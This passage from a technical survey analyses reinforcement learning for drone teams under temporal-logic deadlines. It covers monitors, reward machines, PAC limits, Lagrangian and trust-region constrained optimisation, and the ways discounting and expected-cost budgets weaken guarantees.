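The two sites' counters have $k^2$ live combinations, and two drones can occupy three places in nine ways, so there are $9k^2$ live product states, or 900 when $k=10$. The drones can reach only 135 of those 900, because positions and counters constrain each other. For example, A's counter is 0 exactly when a drone is at A.

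In general, $n$ agents, $m$ places and $s$ sites give up to $m^n k^s$ live product states. For a ten-step deadline:

| Team | Joint positions | Counter combinations | Live product states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 drones, 3 places, 2 sites | 9 | 100 | 900 |
| 10 drones, 3 places, 2 sites | 59,049 | 100 | 5.9 million |
| 10 drones, 11 places, 10 sites | $2.6\times10^{10}$ | $10^{10}$ | $2.6\times10^{20}$ |

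A method that stores a value for every product state and joint action needs even more memory. On the three-place line, a drone has three choices at C and two at either end, so ten drones would need a table with about 28 billion entries. If the drones are interchangeable, only the number at each place matters, which reduces the 59,049 joint positions to 66. The number of counter combinations stays the same, so the team with ten sites would still have about $1.8\times10^{15}$ product states.

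A neural-network policy avoids the table by taking the counters as inputs, one number per site, so ten sites add ten inputs. But this doesn't reduce the number of product states, and some methods, including many shields, have to examine every one.

### Which automaton serves which language

A counter with a failure state can monitor finite and infinite runs with the same transitions. Only the rule for accepting a run changes.

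For LTL on finite traces, the monitor is a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts an episode if the automaton is in an accepting state when the episode ends. With the corrected deadline formula, which has an extra term for the last steps, all $k$ live states are accepting. Without that term, only state 0 is accepting, because the formula then requires a drone to be at A when the episode ends.

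For safety properties on infinite runs, the monitor is a safety automaton, which accepts a run if it never enters the failure state. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) uses the term "unsafe prefix" for a finite sequence of labels whose every continuation violates the property. The counter enters its failure state as soon as it has read an unsafe prefix.

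Full LTL also contains formulas that no finite run can settle. These need a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Two states are enough for $GFa$, an accepting one for steps with a visit and another for steps without. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy $FGa$, "from some step on, a drone is always at A". A nondeterministic automaton can guess when the permanent stay begins, but the correct guess may depend on steps that come after the agent has to choose its action.

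A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton confines the nondeterministic guess to a jump between two deterministic parts. During learning, the agent can take this jump as an extra action. For $FGa$, jumping commits the system to having a drone at A from then on, and any later step without a drone there leads to permanent failure. In a team, the jump changes the shared monitor, so the agents must agree on when to jump.

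Hasanbeig and colleagues choose limit-deterministic automata largely for their size. The standard way to make a nondeterministic automaton deterministic can greatly enlarge it, and a direct translation into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a common alternative, can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Their limit-deterministic automata, which may have several accepting sets, are singly exponential for formulas with no "until" inside an "always", and about as large as the Rabin automata for the rest of LTL. A deadline can be tracked with a counter instead of an automaton of this kind.

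### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each step. It has a set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, a rule for the next state and a rule for the reward. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, note that this reward can depend on the run's history and still be Markovian in the pair of environment state and machine state.

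For example, a machine with only $k+1$ states can implement the fixed penalty for overdue steps. It counts the steps since the last visit and outputs $-w$ whenever the count is $k$ or more. The machine makes the penalty easy to learn from, but the engineer still has to find a suitable $w$.

Even when satisfying the formula is the only aim, a reward machine may not capture that aim. Alur and colleagues show that no method can turn every LTL formula into a discounted reward machine whose optimal policies maximise the probability of satisfying the formula under all transition probabilities of the environment. Methods that also modify the environment do better, but the ones Alur and colleagues review need a discount factor, or a similar parameter, close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

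Translating a temporal-logic formula into a reward machine typically produces a large automaton. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore write the machine by hand and use short STL formulas to define the events that move it between states. They also add the current robustness of these formulas to the agent's observations. This number would not be enough to track a deadline, because the robustness of "some drone was at A within the last ten steps" is the best margin in the window, which is the same whether the visit was one step ago or nine.

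### Tracking signal temporal logic without the history

The most direct way to learn from an STL formula is to add recent observations to the state. For the two drones and a ten-step window, the rules of movement allow about 66 million sequences of joint positions, compared with 900 product states when counters are used. Researchers have recently looked for a more compact representation than the full history that also works for measurements and nested time intervals.

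*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) keeps a list of the requirements still to be met. It translates the formula into an automaton with a clock. Where the formula requires two things at once, the automaton splits into copies, all of which have to succeed. The method stores each copy's clock and divides a total weight of 1 among the copies. The reward at each step is proportional to the total weight of the copies in accepting states. A policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

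The experiments tested the method on five simulated control tasks, including a cart-pole, several robot arms and a robotic hand. The system had to reach one region and then another, return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either, and stay inside safe limits throughout. The method learned to satisfy this specification in all or nearly all runs. Policies that used a recurrent network or a stack of up to 500 past values did much worse once the 30-step limit applied. These baselines also learned from a different reward, the robustness, so their worse results aren't due to memory alone.

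The deadline requirement would cause two problems for this scheme. Its "always" adds a new obligation at every step without a visit, and each new obligation takes half of the "always" part's remaining weight, so the tenth would carry about a thousandth of the total. The list used in the experiments also holds only 50 entries, and would fill up after 50 such steps unless the program deleted settled obligations. A counter avoids both problems, because one visit to a site settles all of its open obligations, so only the oldest matters.

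Another option is to fix the timing in advance, so that the policy needs only a clock to track the specification. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) first computes a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. Any path that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The policy takes the system's state and the current time as input, and the reward is highest at the centre of the tube and negative outside it.

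In case studies with a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft, computing the tube took from about one second to one minute, and training took 15 minutes to an hour. The learned policies satisfied their specifications and kept within limits on force or torque, which an existing tube controller for the spacecraft exceeded. But the cart-pole briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12, and the method does not formally guarantee that this won't happen. Jagabathula and colleagues leave teams to future work. For the drones, a tube would be a fixed timetable. If wind delayed a visit, the next one would still be due at its original time, whereas a counter would restart from the actual visit.

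*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) breaks a formula into subgoals with set times, such as "reach A at step 35", and trains a policy that takes those times as input. It then uses the policy's estimates of future reward to search for better times. The state includes the step number, the number of subgoals completed and flags for conditions that must hold throughout.

Across five simulated systems, TGPO's task success rate was on average 31.6 per cent higher than the best baseline's. It succeeded on 86 per cent of trials with a quadrotor and 62 per cent with a four-legged robot, where most baselines stayed below 10 per cent. On the simplest system, with the same reward throughout, the policy succeeded 85 per cent of the time when both the step number and the flags were added to its state, 48 per cent with only the step number added, and 11 per cent with neither.

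TGPO does not handle "always eventually", which is the form of a recurring deadline. Meng and colleagues note that it could represent such formulas by adding one time variable for every step that the "always" covers. A 100-step mission with a ten-step deadline would need 91 variables per site, and they have tested at most five in total.

### What a finite amount of experience can guarantee

Even with the right monitor, an agent is limited in what it can learn about formulas that cover an infinite run. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when an algorithm can be probably approximately correct (PAC) in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, such an algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\varepsilon$,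 $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

They prove that such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always decides whether it is true. Their simplest counterexample has a starting state and two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability $p$, the other leads with probability $p$ to a state from which the goal is out of reach, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which action is which and learns nothing until it leaves the starting state. Any PAC algorithm for this problem needs at least

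$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta=0.05$ this is 230 samples if $p$ is 0.01 and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be as small as one likes, no finite number of samples is enough for every environment. In tests of existing algorithms, Yang and colleagues found that the number of samples needed did rise steeply as $p$ fell.

Alur and colleagues independently prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties either, because an arbitrarily small change in a transition probability can move the chance of staying safe forever from 1 to 0. A requirement to meet a deadline every time, forever, is a safety property, so the limit applies to it even though each deadline is only $k$ steps long. The limit also applies to teams, since the single-agent problem is a special case of the multi-agent one.

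The limit does not apply to a deadline requirement on a mission of fixed length. Suppose a drone can serve A by landing or by hovering, and one of these options has a one-in-a-million chance per step of permanently disabling the drone. In 100,000 trial steps with the faulty option, the fault would not appear about 90 per cent of the time. If the mission never ends, the faulty option is certain to cause a missed deadline eventually. On a 100-step mission, the fault lowers the probability of success by at most 0.0001, so the wrong choice is still nearly optimal. Fixing the mission length adds the step number to the product state, which multiplies the 900 states of the ten-step example by the number of steps in the mission.

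For endless runs, extra knowledge can restore a guarantee. Alur and colleagues list methods that work if the learner knows the smallest positive transition probability or which transitions are possible. The every-run guarantee depends only on which transitions are possible, because the size of a positive probability doesn't affect whether a forbidden run can occur.

### What each agent has to observe

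Under decentralised execution, an agent may not know the state of the team's monitor. In the earlier two-drone example, the first drone visits A at steps 1 and 5 and the second visits at step 3, so the team's counter never rises above 1. But if the first drone resets its own counter only on its own visits, that counter reaches 3 at step 4, and the drone would wrongly record that the team had missed a three-step deadline.

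A drone's own count is never lower than the team's, so a drone that relies on it makes unnecessary visits but doesn't miss required ones. The extra visits reduce the reward. If each drone guards both sites on its own, the team can meet deadlines of $k \ge 4$ but earns only $2-4/k$ per step. At $k=10$ this is 1.6, compared with 1.8 for a coordinated team.

The drones can avoid this by telling each other whenever they visit a site. Each then runs its own copy of the monitor, and the copies agree as long as every message arrives. A lost message can make a count too high but never too low. Even identical copies don't determine which drone should go. If both drones are at C when A is due, both may leave for A, or each may wait for the other.

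Fixed duties remove this ambiguity and the need for messages. If the first drone is responsible for A and the second for B, each can update the one counter it needs using only its own position, and in calm air the team still earns $2-2/k$. But if the first drone breaks down, the second cannot detect this and take over.

In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) split a team's reward machine into one machine per agent. They give conditions that a program can check, under which the team completes its task if every agent completes its part. Each agent learns from its local state and an abstract summary of its teammates. In three small test environments, their method found a successful team policy about ten times faster than a centralised learner.

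*Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) generates reward machines automatically from a task description and a simplified model of the environment. It also specifies which propositions each agent can observe. In one test environment, three agents press coloured buttons to lower walls so that the first agent can reach a goal. The first agent observes the yellow and red buttons and the goal, but not the green button, which only its teammates need to know about. By the same reasoning, an agent in a deadline task must observe every visit to a site if its own choices depend on that site's counter.

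*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) points out that such methods assume the agents depend only weakly on each other, because each agent's machine has to stay small for learning to be efficient. That assumption holds when each drone has its own site, but not when the drones take turns at every site, since each drone then needs the counters for all the sites.

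## Constrained policy optimisation: putting a price on violations

Once the monitor is part of the state, a learning algorithm can count missed deadlines and penalise them. The theory of these penalties is simplest when a single controller observes the whole product state and chooses the joint action, so the two drones can be treated as one agent.

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the learning problem as

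$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $d$ the budget. This is the form of the expected-cost guarantee, but a suitable cost turns it into a probability guarantee. Suppose the controller pays 1 at the step when the monitor enters its failure state and nothing at any other step. The monitor enters that state at most once per episode, so $J_C$ is the probability that an episode violates the specification. *Assured RL* (2020) derives the same identity for runs that end at their first violation.

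### A price at which the best policy flips

In this example, episodes last 100 steps in calm air, both drones start at C, the deadline is $k=4$ and the budget is $d=0.1$, so one episode in ten may violate the specification. The average reward per step, $J_R$, is at most 1.5 for a controller that meets every deadline and 2 for one that ignores them. Missing one deadline in an episode counts as the same violation as missing them all, so a controller that has missed one gains nothing by meeting the rest.

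The Lagrangian replaces the budget with a price:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each violating episode costs $\lambda$.

| Policy | Reward per step | Violating episodes | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all deadlines | 1.5 | 0% | $1.5+0.1\lambda$ |
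| Ignore the deadlines | 2 | 100% | $2-0.9\lambda$ |
| Ignore them in one episode in ten | 1.55 | 10% | 1.55 |

Below $\lambda=0.5$ the best policy ignores the deadlines, and above it the best policy keeps them. At exactly 0.5 both score 1.55, and so does every mixture of the two. Only the mixture in the last row uses the budget exactly. It earns $0.9\times1.5+0.1\times2=1.55$ per step, and no policy within the budget can earn more, because episodes without a violation earn at most 1.5 per step and episodes with one earn at most 2.

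The controller carries out the mixture by tossing a biased coin once, just before the first deadline. It needs the step number in its state so that it doesn't toss again later, but it doesn't need to store the result, because the monitor's failure state records it.

Knowing the optimal multiplier is therefore not enough to solve the constrained problem. An ordinary algorithm run at $\lambda=0.5$ may return any of the tied policies, including the one that misses every deadline. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that fixing the multiplier at its optimal value reduces the constrained problem to an ordinary one.

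### Why training oscillates

An engineer doesn't know the value 0.5 in advance, so the algorithm has to search for it. It improves the policy at the current price, estimates how often the new policy violates the specification, and then adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

If $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is $\alpha=0.1$, and the controller finds the best policy for each $\lambda$ exactly, the first six policies ignore the deadlines, and each raises $\lambda$ by 0.09. At 0.54 the controller starts meeting the deadlines, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.01 per update until it drops below 0.5. One update with a policy that ignores the deadlines then raises it to 0.58. Training then repeats a cycle of ten updates, nine with a policy that never violates the specification and one with a policy that always does. A smaller $\alpha$ makes $\lambda$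 swing less, but the policy still switches between the same two extremes.

The average over these policies behaves much better than any one of them. Among the first 100 policies, 15 ignore the deadlines, and among the first 1,000, 105 do, so the share approaches the permitted 10 per cent. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) therefore outputs a mixture that picks one of the past policies at random at the start of each run, and notes that such methods can fail to converge without averaging. Using this mixture with neural networks requires storing every past network, because averaging the networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour.

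Ding and colleagues object that individual policies can commit large violations even when the average is good. An engineer who deploys the last policy from the cycle above has a one in ten chance of getting one that misses the deadlines on every mission. A learner that changes its policy gradually has the same problem. Let $p$ be its probability of ignoring the deadlines in an episode. The learner raises $p$ while $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and $\lambda$ rises while $p$ is above 0.1, so the pair $(p,\lambda)$ circles the solution $(0.1,\,0.5)$ instead of approaching it.

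Ding and colleagues propose two ways to make the last policy converge. One adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in the multiplier, which make the policy and multiplier converge to a point near the solution. The other takes "optimistic" gradient steps, which use recent gradients to estimate the next one. They prove that both methods converge, and that slightly tightening the limit on expected cost can keep the last policy within the original limit.

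Other methods change how the multiplier moves. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop and uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. The usual multiplier update is a special case of its rule. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns a separate multiplier for each state, adds a quadratic penalty with factor $\rho$. In the drones' problem, such a penalty makes the best response to a multiplier $\lambda$ near 0.5 equal to $p=0.1+(0.5-\lambda)/\rho$. This response changes smoothly with $\lambda$ and equals 0.1 at $\lambda=0.5$, so the policy no longer flips.

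Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching by training a policy that takes the multipliers as inputs and continuing to update the multipliers after deployment. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. They prove that the resulting runs meet every long-run average requirement with probability one, and that the loss of reward is at most proportional to the step size. In their test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. A required share of time is weaker than a deadline, though, because an agent can spend 20 per cent of its time at a site and still stay away for a thousand consecutive steps.

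### Zero duality gap

For any multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is at least the best reward within the budget, because the Lagrangian of any policy within the budget is at least that policy's reward. The dual value is the smallest of these maxima over all $\lambda \ge 0$. For the drones it is the minimum over $\lambda$ of $\max(1.5+0.1\lambda,\ 2-0.9\lambda)$, which is 1.55. The best reward within the budget is also 1.55, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the two, is zero.

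In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that the duality gap is zero for single-agent problems with discounted returns, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The theorem also assumes that the controller can use any randomised policy.

The proof uses the best achievable reward as a function of the budget. If one policy is best for a small budget and another for a large one, a mixture of the two earns the average reward at the average budget. The function is therefore concave, which together with Slater's condition rules out a duality gap. A single policy can reproduce the mixture, and the proof of this uses occupation measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Any weighted average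 of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy.

For the drones, the best reward is $1.5+0.5d$, where $d$ is the allowed fraction of violating episodes and the slope, 0.5, is the multiplier. Each extra percentage point of violating episodes therefore raises the best reward by 0.005 per step. The result fails without randomisation, because in calm air a deterministic controller violates the specification in every episode or in none. Its best reward is 1.5 for any allowance below 100 per cent, but the dual value at $d=0.1$ is still 1.55, which leaves a gap of 0.05.

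Slater's condition rules out a budget of zero, because no policy can violate the specification with probability below zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the guarantee that every run satisfies the specification. Even with a positive budget, the optimal multiplier can be large if the margin is small. Ding and colleagues show that it is at most the reward that a strictly compliant policy gives up, divided by that policy's margin. In the drones' case the bound is $(1.55-1.5)/0.1=0.5$, which equals the optimal multiplier.

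Neural networks cannot represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the gap for policies with a fixed number of parameters. If such policies can approximate every policy to within $\varepsilon$, the gap is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. They acknowledge that commonly used networks are not flexible enough for this bound to apply, because they typically output only a mean and perhaps a variance.

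They tested the theory on a grid with two bridges, where the shorter route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. When they computed the best policy for each price on violations exactly, the gap effectively vanished. When they took only one gradient step per price, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. With a very coarse representation of the grid, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

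### Trust regions

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, limits how far the policy can move in one update and checks the budget before each move. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it chooses

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

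The advantage $A_R(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_k$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi_k$ throughout, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. The averages use the states that $\pi_k$ visits, so the algorithm can assess a new policy without running it. These estimates are reliable only for policies close to $\pi_k$, so the last condition limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities change. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region.

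CPO also computes multipliers, but it solves for them from scratch at every update. The alternating method keeps its multiplier from one update to the next and raises it only after too many violations have occurred. Suppose the drones' controller has already learned both how to meet the deadlines and how to ignore them, and only has to set the probability $p$ of ignoring them. With exact estimates, CPO would raise $p$ gradually from a low starting value and stop at 0.1, without oscillating around that value.

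For a single update, Achiam and colleagues prove the bound

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the second term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. Even if $\epsilon_C$ is only 0.001, the bound permits a violation probability above 1, so it rules out nothing. They also derive an update that would never exceed the budget, but its steps would be too small for practical use.

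The practical algorithm approximates further by treating the return and the cost as linear in the network's parameters. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within budget. If no step in the trust region meets the budget, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

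The experiments used a simulated point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In one task the robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower zone, and in another they collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every test. The alternating method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training, for example when the ant learned to run at around iteration 350. Starting the method's multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

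Fixed penalties did worse. With a coefficient of 1, the ant accumulated very large costs, and with 5 it never learned to earn any reward. These constraints concern only the robot's current position, so enforcing a deadline would first require adding a monitor to the state.

### From a formula to a cost

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assigns a cost of 1 to every state that breaks a safety condition, so an episode's cost is zero exactly when no state breaks it. Counting every bad state gives the learner more information than a single pass-or-fail result at the end. For deadlines, the monitor provides a similar signal by counting overdue steps.

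*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several rules at once. Its method, PPO-LTL, builds on PPO, a learning algorithm that uses clipping to limit each policy change. A separate Büchi automaton monitors each rule and emits a cost when the agent breaks it, with larger weights for more important rules. Each rule also has its own budget and multiplier. To update the policy, PPO-LTL multiplies each rule's cost advantage by that rule's multiplier and subtracts the results from the reward advantage. Separate budgets matter for the drones because a single budget for overdue steps at both sites would let the controller use all of it at B.

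Zhang and colleagues tested PPO-LTL with three random seeds on two simulators, ZonesEnv and CARLA. In ZonesEnv, a robot moves between coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". CARLA simulates driving.

| Method | ZonesEnv reward | ZonesEnv wall hits | CARLA collision rate | CARLA route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 17.95 | 3.7% | 0.262 | 0.013 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.233 | 0.077 |
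| PPO with a shield | 15.92 | 12.0% | 0.267 | 0.072 |
| PPO-LTL, strict | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.143 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.170 | 0.236 |

The strict version cut the collision rate by 45 per cent relative to plain PPO, although the standard deviations, 0.110 and 0.115, are large compared with the difference. Its average cost in CARLA was 0.25 against a limit of 0.02, so by that measure it did not meet its constraint. The relaxed version met its constraint, with a cost of 0.08 against a limit of 0.1. In ZonesEnv, plain PPO hit walls least often. PPO with an ordinary multiplier earned the most reward there but did not follow the temporal rules, with a violation cost of 56.98.

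It is also unclear how much the temporal rules contributed. A variant that penalised only collisions, with a loose limit, completed slightly more of the route in CARLA than the relaxed PPO-LTL (0.269), with a collision rate of 0.193. The monitors added only about 4 per cent to the training time in ZonesEnv.

The convergence theorem for PPO-LTL is weak. It bounds the average size of the multiplier's updates divided by the step size, a ratio that would be near zero if training had settled. But the bound includes a term on the order of the largest possible difference between cost and budget, and this term does not shrink with more training. The ratio can never exceed that difference anyway, so the theorem doesn't show that violations decrease.

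### How discounting distorts deadlines

CPO and PPO-LTL both define their budgets over discounted costs. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 200 counts for $0.99^{200}\approx0.13$ as much as one at the start. If every violation happened at step 200, a budget of 0.1 would allow 75 per cent of missions to violate the specification. From step 230 onwards, a violation counts for less than 0.1, so the controller could abandon the deadlines on every mission and still stay within the budget.

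Discounting the reward as well does not discourage the controller from postponing violations. If it abandons the deadlines later, the extra reward and the penalty shrink by the same factor. On an endless mission, a team that keeps every deadline for about 230 steps and then stops fails on every run. Yet its discounted return and cost are almost the same as those of a team that ignores the deadlines from the start on one run in ten and keeps them on the rest.

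An undiscounted cost over a fixed-length episode avoids the distortion. The distortion remains when the discounted budget must hold with probability one, a formulation included in the survey by Wachi and colleagues. With a threshold of 0.1, every run could still miss a deadline after step 230 and stay within budget. The discount is harmless only if the threshold is zero, because any miss then exceeds the threshold.

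### Satisfaction first, reward second

In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) look for the policy with the lowest running cost, such as energy or time, among those with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Their method does not use a violation budget.

Their method turns this into a problem of reaching the right states. In the product of the environment and the automaton, it finds the accepting end components, which are sets of states where the controller can stay for ever, move between any two states, and keep returning to an accepting state. Inside such a set, the controller can satisfy the formula with probability one. The method therefore plans the lowest-cost long-run behaviour within each set, and then the lowest-cost route into the sets from among the routes most likely to reach them.

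Voloshin and colleagues assume a known lower bound $\beta$ on every positive transition probability so that these sets can be found from finite data. The drones' rarest wind outcome has probability 0.1, so the chance of never seeing it in 66 trials of an action is below 0.001. They also assume that every cost is positive and that the learner can query a simulator from any state and action.

Under these assumptions, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy comes within $\varepsilon_\varphi$ of the best satisfaction probability and within $\varepsilon_V$ of the best cost. The number of samples needed per state and action includes a term proportional to $1/\beta$ and another proportional to $1/(\varepsilon_V^2\,\varepsilon_\varphi^4)$. Halving the permitted error in the satisfaction probability makes the second term 16 times as large.

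In a small Pacman game, where the agent had to collect food and always avoid a ghost, the method learned a good policy from about 11 samples per state and action, far fewer than the 350 or so that the theory required just to find the end components. It approached a satisfaction probability of 1 much faster than an earlier learning method, LCRL, whether or not LCRL's reward included extra hints. On a discretised version of mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to reach a flag on a hill, LCRL did fairly well with hints but failed without them.

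This ordering of goals can sacrifice a lot of reward. If the drones start at A and B in the wind, the method keeps them there forever and they earn nothing, since it has no setting for trading a little certainty for more reward. Voloshin and colleagues also note that a policy may take extremely long to complete each round if the formula specifies only "eventually". One of their remedies is to write explicit time limits into the formula.

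Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, pursue the same order of goals with neural networks and continuous movement. They add $\lambda$ times a satisfaction score to the ordinary return. As in Almanac, the score rewards visits to accepting states and discounts only at those visits. If a gap $\epsilon$ separates the best score from the score of every policy that falls short of it, any fixed weight above

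$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)}$$

makes the best policy one with the highest score, where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards per step. The exact weight doesn't matter here because the aim is maximal satisfaction. For the same reason, any price above 0.5 makes the drones keep every deadline in calm air. In practice nobody knows $\epsilon$, so Shah and colleagues tune the weight by hand.

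Rewards for accepting states are rare when a task has many stages. CyclER lists the paths and cycles through the automaton that lead to accepting states and gives partial credit for progress along them. After each stretch of experience, it picks the path or cycle on which the agent got furthest. If that path has three transitions, each new one earns a third of a point. An agent that has to visit red, green and yellow regions in turn gets credit for red and green even if it never reaches yellow.

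In FlatWorld, a two-dimensional map, the agent had to keep visiting the three regions and avoid a blue one, while small bonus areas offered ordinary reward. CyclER reached the accepting state 2.0 times per run and earned a reward of 45.3. An earlier method, LCER, which had the same bonuses but no partial credit, earned 103.4 but never completed a round. CyclER also reached accepting states 1.8 times per run in a robot simulation with four zones to visit, and 2.6 times per run in another with buttons to press among moving obstacles. None of the other methods that also pursued the ordinary reward ever reached an accepting state in these two simulations.

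The weight $\lambda$ had much the same effect in FlatWorld as the price has in the drones' problem:

| $\lambda$ | Accepting visits per run | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

As the weight rises from 200 to 300, the learned policy switches from ignoring the task to completing it, and loses almost half of its ordinary reward. Raising the weight further changes little.

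CyclER's partial credit would help little with deadlines. Every live state of a deadline monitor is accepting, so the agent already receives a reward at each step until it misses a deadline, and there is no long sequence of stages for CyclER to break up.

### What "guarantee" means for these methods

An optimal policy for a constrained Markov decision process is guaranteed to meet the violation limit only on average. The best policy for the drones violates the specification in the full 10 per cent of episodes allowed, because violating it less often would reduce the reward. Checking even this average takes many runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates expected cost from a finite number of separate evaluation runs, so its estimates can be imprecise. With 100 test episodes and a true violation rate of 10 per cent, the standard error of the estimated rate is 3 percentage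 points.

The alternating method guarantees nothing about the policy in use during training. In the example above, its first six policies violated the specification in every episode. Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training, but Mestres and colleagues list it among the methods that generally do not. The proofs support Mestres and colleagues, because the only update proven to satisfy the constraints is the one that Achiam and colleagues set aside as too slow.

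Mestres and colleagues prove a bound on violations that holds throughout training. Each update takes the direction that improves reward and changes it only as much as needed to keep the estimated constraint satisfied. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes per update. For a 10 per cent allowance, 1,000 updates, an estimation error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires at least 180,000 episodes per update. A further condition on the gradients becomes stricter as the number of policy parameters grows. They also used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but some of the theorem's assumptions did not hold in those experiments.

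A budget for expected cost may do very little to limit the cost of a single run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that, at each step, can either stop or take an action that earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy takes the action five times and stops. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, a policy that takes the action with probability 5/6 at each step, and otherwise stops, is also optimal and earns the same expected reward. About a third of its runs exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in seven exceed 10.

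*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for limiting the probability of a violation directly, and derives bounds under which this gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than limiting cumulative cost. But a limit on probability doesn't control how bad a violating run is. The earlier policy that spends one mission in twenty entirely at C is an example.

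## Several policies under one shared constraint

With a four-step deadline and a 10 per cent violation allowance, a single controller earns a reward of 1.55 per step by tossing a biased coin to decide whether to ignore both deadlines for the episode. Two drones with separate policies can do the same if they share the coin tosses, for example by loading the same list of random numbers before take-off. Without shared tosses, they may earn less, and a multiplier may no longer lead to the best policies within the violation allowance.

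### What a shared coin is worth

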